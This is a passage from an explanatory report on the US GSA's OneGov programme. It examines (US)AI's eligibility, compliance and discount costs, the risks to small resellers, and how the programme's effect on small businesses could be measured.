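(US)AI's federal sales probably put it below Tier 4, or close to the bottom of it. Sweetspot counts just under $60 million in federal awards over the company's lifetime. That averages less than $3 million a year over the 21 years since it first registered as a federal contractor.

Recent sales are probably higher than that average. About $29.7 million of the total is for contracts that Sweetspot lists as active. If (US)AI received all of it over three years, it would average $9.9 million a year, just short of Tier 4, and other contracts from those years could push the average above $10 million. Spread over five years, the $29.7 million would average $5.9 million a year.

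(US)AI only just passes the five-agency test. G2Xchange, a website that tracks federal contracts, divides the company's federal work among nine offices, with 55% from the State Department. The others include offices in the Departments of Health and Human Services, Homeland Security and Transportation, and in the GSA itself. The Federal Railroad Administration, part of Transportation, accounts for only 1.5%. These figures cover past work, so (US)AI may have fewer than five agencies as customers today.

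The GSA does not appear to have explained why it admitted (US)AI, so other small companies cannot know what to copy. But the tiers are not a strict barrier. The GSA announced its agreement with Perplexity in November 2025, when the company was about three years old and very unlikely to have had $500 million in annual federal sales. A company below Tier 4 can reasonably submit the questionnaire and an offer, as long as its business does not depend on being accepted.

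### What it costs to take part

#### The Schedule contract

A company must keep reporting to the GSA after it wins a Schedule contract. The GSA's draft instructions for 2026 offers, *DRAFT SCP FSS 001 Refresh 33*, require contractors in every product category to report each item they sell. The GSA may reject an offer that does not follow all the instructions. A company replacing an older Schedule contract can keep both the old and new contracts for a time, but must agree not to seek new business under the old one.

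Many makers leave this work to resellers, according to an industry source in Washington Technology's *GSA's new procurement strategy challenges the reseller ecosystem* (2025). According to the article, makers have paid large settlements under the False Claims Act, a law against cheating the government, often while trying to follow the rules. A ten-person company that sells directly takes on this legal risk itself and may need to pay for specialist advice.

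#### Security and compliance

FedRAMP authorization takes money and staff time before a company makes its first sale, and meeting the GSA's AI clause adds to the cost. Companies that want defence work may also need the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how contractors protect sensitive military information.

For the certification, Colossal Contracting, a veteran-owned technology reseller, had to build a system for sensitive information, buy software licences, and pay for a preliminary review and then the audit (Closson, 2026, *Testimony of Anthony Closson* to the House Small Business Committee). A large company can spread these costs over many more sales.

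#### Thin margins

The larger the discount, the more licences a company must sell to recover these fixed costs. Suppose compliance, audits and reporting cost $300,000 a year, and each licence has a list price of $1,000 and costs $200 to host and support. At 20% off, each licence contributes $600, so the company must sell 500 a year to break even. Raising the discount to 40% cuts the contribution to $400 and increases the number it must sell to 750.

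In the research firm IDC's *OneGov Program How Tech Suppliers Can Partner*, analyst Massimiliano Claps warns technology suppliers against a "race to the bottom" on discounts and recommends competing on how well a product serves an agency's particular mission. This is good advice for a small company, which can't afford to match Microsoft's offer of a free first year of its Copilot assistant. But the GSA's criteria require a discount at least as good as any the company already gives.

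#### Supporting many agencies

A OneGov price is open to every eligible agency at once, but a small company may have enough staff to serve only a few. HigherGov estimates that the State Department's Archangel order has 27 full-time workers, so five more orders of that size would require another 135 people. An agency that buys only licences would need far less help, but even a few hours a week for each of 20 agencies could overwhelm a small support team.

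Agencies can also place orders quickly. In FedScoop's *GSA leaders on OneGov*, GSA officials said the Transportation Department completed an $89 million deal with Google in about 22 days. A small company that needed three months to hire and clear staff could lose such an order, or win it and then serve the agency badly.

The safest approach is for a small firm to arrange help with large orders in advance. When the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services bought from Amazon through OneGov, Amazon was responsible for the price and the platform, and GDIT did the integration work as a subcontractor. A small firm could likewise hire an integrator for each large order. It could also form a contractor team arrangement, in which two or more Schedule contractors combine their products and services to fill one order.

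A direct GSA contract does not provide a sales force, and (US)AI already has an outside partner in its distributor, Carahsoft. Nguyen expected Carahsoft's reach and reseller network to help the company expand.

### What small resellers could lose

OneGov could take business away from small resellers because they depend on sales that the GSA wants makers to handle directly. Closson told the House committee that, by industry estimates, 70% to 80% of federal technology sales go through resellers and other intermediaries. The exact share is uncertain, and estimates of the market's size differ widely. Closson valued the US market for these resellers at $422.4 million in 2023, while the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members include resellers, puts it at well over $100 billion a year.

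Closson supports OneGov's aims but worries about how resellers will pay for their work. Resellers often advise agencies and install products without charging separately, and cover the cost from a narrow margin on the product. Colossal, for example, once stored a large order of networking equipment because neither the customer nor the manufacturer had room for it. If the maker sells the product directly, the reseller loses the margin that paid for such help.

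The agency may not save much either. Suppose a reseller charges $1 million for software, keeps $60,000 and spends $50,000 of that on installation. If the agency buys the software directly for $940,000 and pays someone else $50,000 to install it, it saves $10,000, or 1%. It saves the full $60,000 only if it needs no help with installation or the software maker provides it free.

#### Do resellers charge too much?

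The GSA suspects that some do. In 2025 it asked ten resellers for details of all their government contracts and said it might cap their markups, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Asks 10 VARs for Contract Details, Taxpayer Friendly Pricing*. (A VAR, or value-added reseller, provides services along with the product.) In January 2026 the GSA asked the whole industry detailed questions after finding "significant variance" in services and markups, according to *GSA Seeks Industry Input On Value Added By IT Resellers*, by the law firm Wiley.

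The Coalition replied in its letter *Request for Information on Value Added Resellers* (2026) that if makers could deliver the same service for less, they would already have replaced resellers in the commercial market. It added in *Attachment on GSA RFI* (2026) that makers charge trained, authorised resellers lower prices, and that the resellers can pass on the savings. It also opposed requiring resellers to list their products and services separately, partly because small companies often lack the accounting systems to do so.

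The Coalition's argument is stronger for complicated purchases than for simple ones. A reseller that connects products from five makers does work that no single maker would do. But the survival of resellers does not prove that agencies get the lowest price. The Coalition notes that some makers avoid selling directly because of the government's special contract terms, so an agency may have no direct price to compare with the reseller's.

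In June 2026 the GSA published a summary of the 136 responses to its questions about a Schedule category for hardware. According to the Coalition's *What's Next for Value Added Resellers* (2026), the summary's main points included that a reseller's value is "in the service, not product markup" and that government work costs more. Hardware needs storage, shipping and returns, so the findings may not apply to a software licence that an agency can download.

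#### The GSA's answer

The GSA expects software makers to keep using resellers, but often as subcontractors. At an industry event that FedScoop covered, Lawrence Hale, a senior GSA technology official, denied that the programme is against resellers. "We're anti-fragmentation," he said. He added that makers with direct contracts would have to show "meaningful subcontracting and partnering" with small businesses. The GSA makes the same promise in its FAQ, but the FAQ sets no minimum share of the work and no penalty for falling short.

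In *Request for Comment GSA Seeks Input on Value Added Reseller Market*, the law firm PilieroMazza doubts that makers will share the work unless the government requires it, and argues that the GSA should at least enforce small-business subcontracting requirements in makers' contracts. Federal rules generally require subcontracting plans only from large contractors, so a direct contract with a small maker such as (US)AI gives small resellers less protection than one with Microsoft.

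The danger is greatest for resellers that mainly process orders and send invoices, because a maker with its own contract can do both. Resellers that install, connect and support products have more to offer as subcontractors. They would still lose some independence, because the maker would choose its partners and negotiate their pay, whereas agencies can now choose among competing resellers.

Most of this harm has probably not happened yet, because many OneGov offers still go through resellers. But Stewart, speaking at the same event as Hale, said the GSA was ready to "double down on direct contracts", so small resellers have good reason to build up their service work now.

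### What small makers could gain

OneGov could help a small software firm by giving it a contract in its own name and one published discount to offer every agency. The firm can deal with its customers directly and does not have to give a reseller part of each sale. Its orders also count towards agencies' small-business targets.

In its FAQ, the GSA treats small businesses mainly as partners of larger makers, so the programme is not designed around small software firms. The tiers also favour established suppliers, because the GSA gives priority to companies with more than $10 million in annual federal sales, a level that a new company might need a OneGov agreement to reach.

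Small software makers also have to compete with the discounts OneGov has obtained from large companies. A small company selling an AI writing assistant, for example, would have struggled to win customers while agencies could get ChatGPT for a dollar. Specialised products such as Archangel face less competition from general chatbots, but they compete with large security companies offering discounts of 50% or more.

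(US)AI's contract shows that a small software maker can get a OneGov agreement, and CORAS and Perplexity may have been small as well. But even three companies would be too few to show that OneGov helps small makers in general, especially since none has published its OneGov sales.

### Measuring the effect on small businesses

Small businesses won $183.5 billion in federal contracts in fiscal year 2024, nearly 29% of the total, according to Closson. OneGov had not yet begun, so these figures can serve only as a baseline for judging the programme's effect. A later fall in these figures could also have other causes, such as budget cuts or the overhaul of federal purchasing rules.

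The official share can also be misleading. Suppose an agency buys $10 million of a large maker's software through a small reseller that keeps $500,000. The full $10 million counts as a small-business contract, though $9.5 million goes to the large maker. If the agency instead buys directly from the maker, which pays a small integrator $1 million for installation, the small-business total for direct federal contracts falls by $10 million even though small firms receive twice as much.

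Congress could protect small firms' share more directly. The House Small Business Committee has unanimously approved H.R. 2804, which would put the "Rule of Two" into law. Under this rule, an agency reserves a purchase for small businesses if it expects at least two capable ones to offer fair prices. Closson supports the bill because agencies apply the rule inconsistently. The bill could help small makers as well as resellers, but only where at least two small companies can meet the agency's need.

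The GSA could settle much of the argument with data it already requires. Schedule contractors have to report each item they sell, so the agency could publish how much small resellers and small makers earned from a product before and after its OneGov deal. It would also need subcontract figures, because sales reports would not show the work that makers pass on to small partners.
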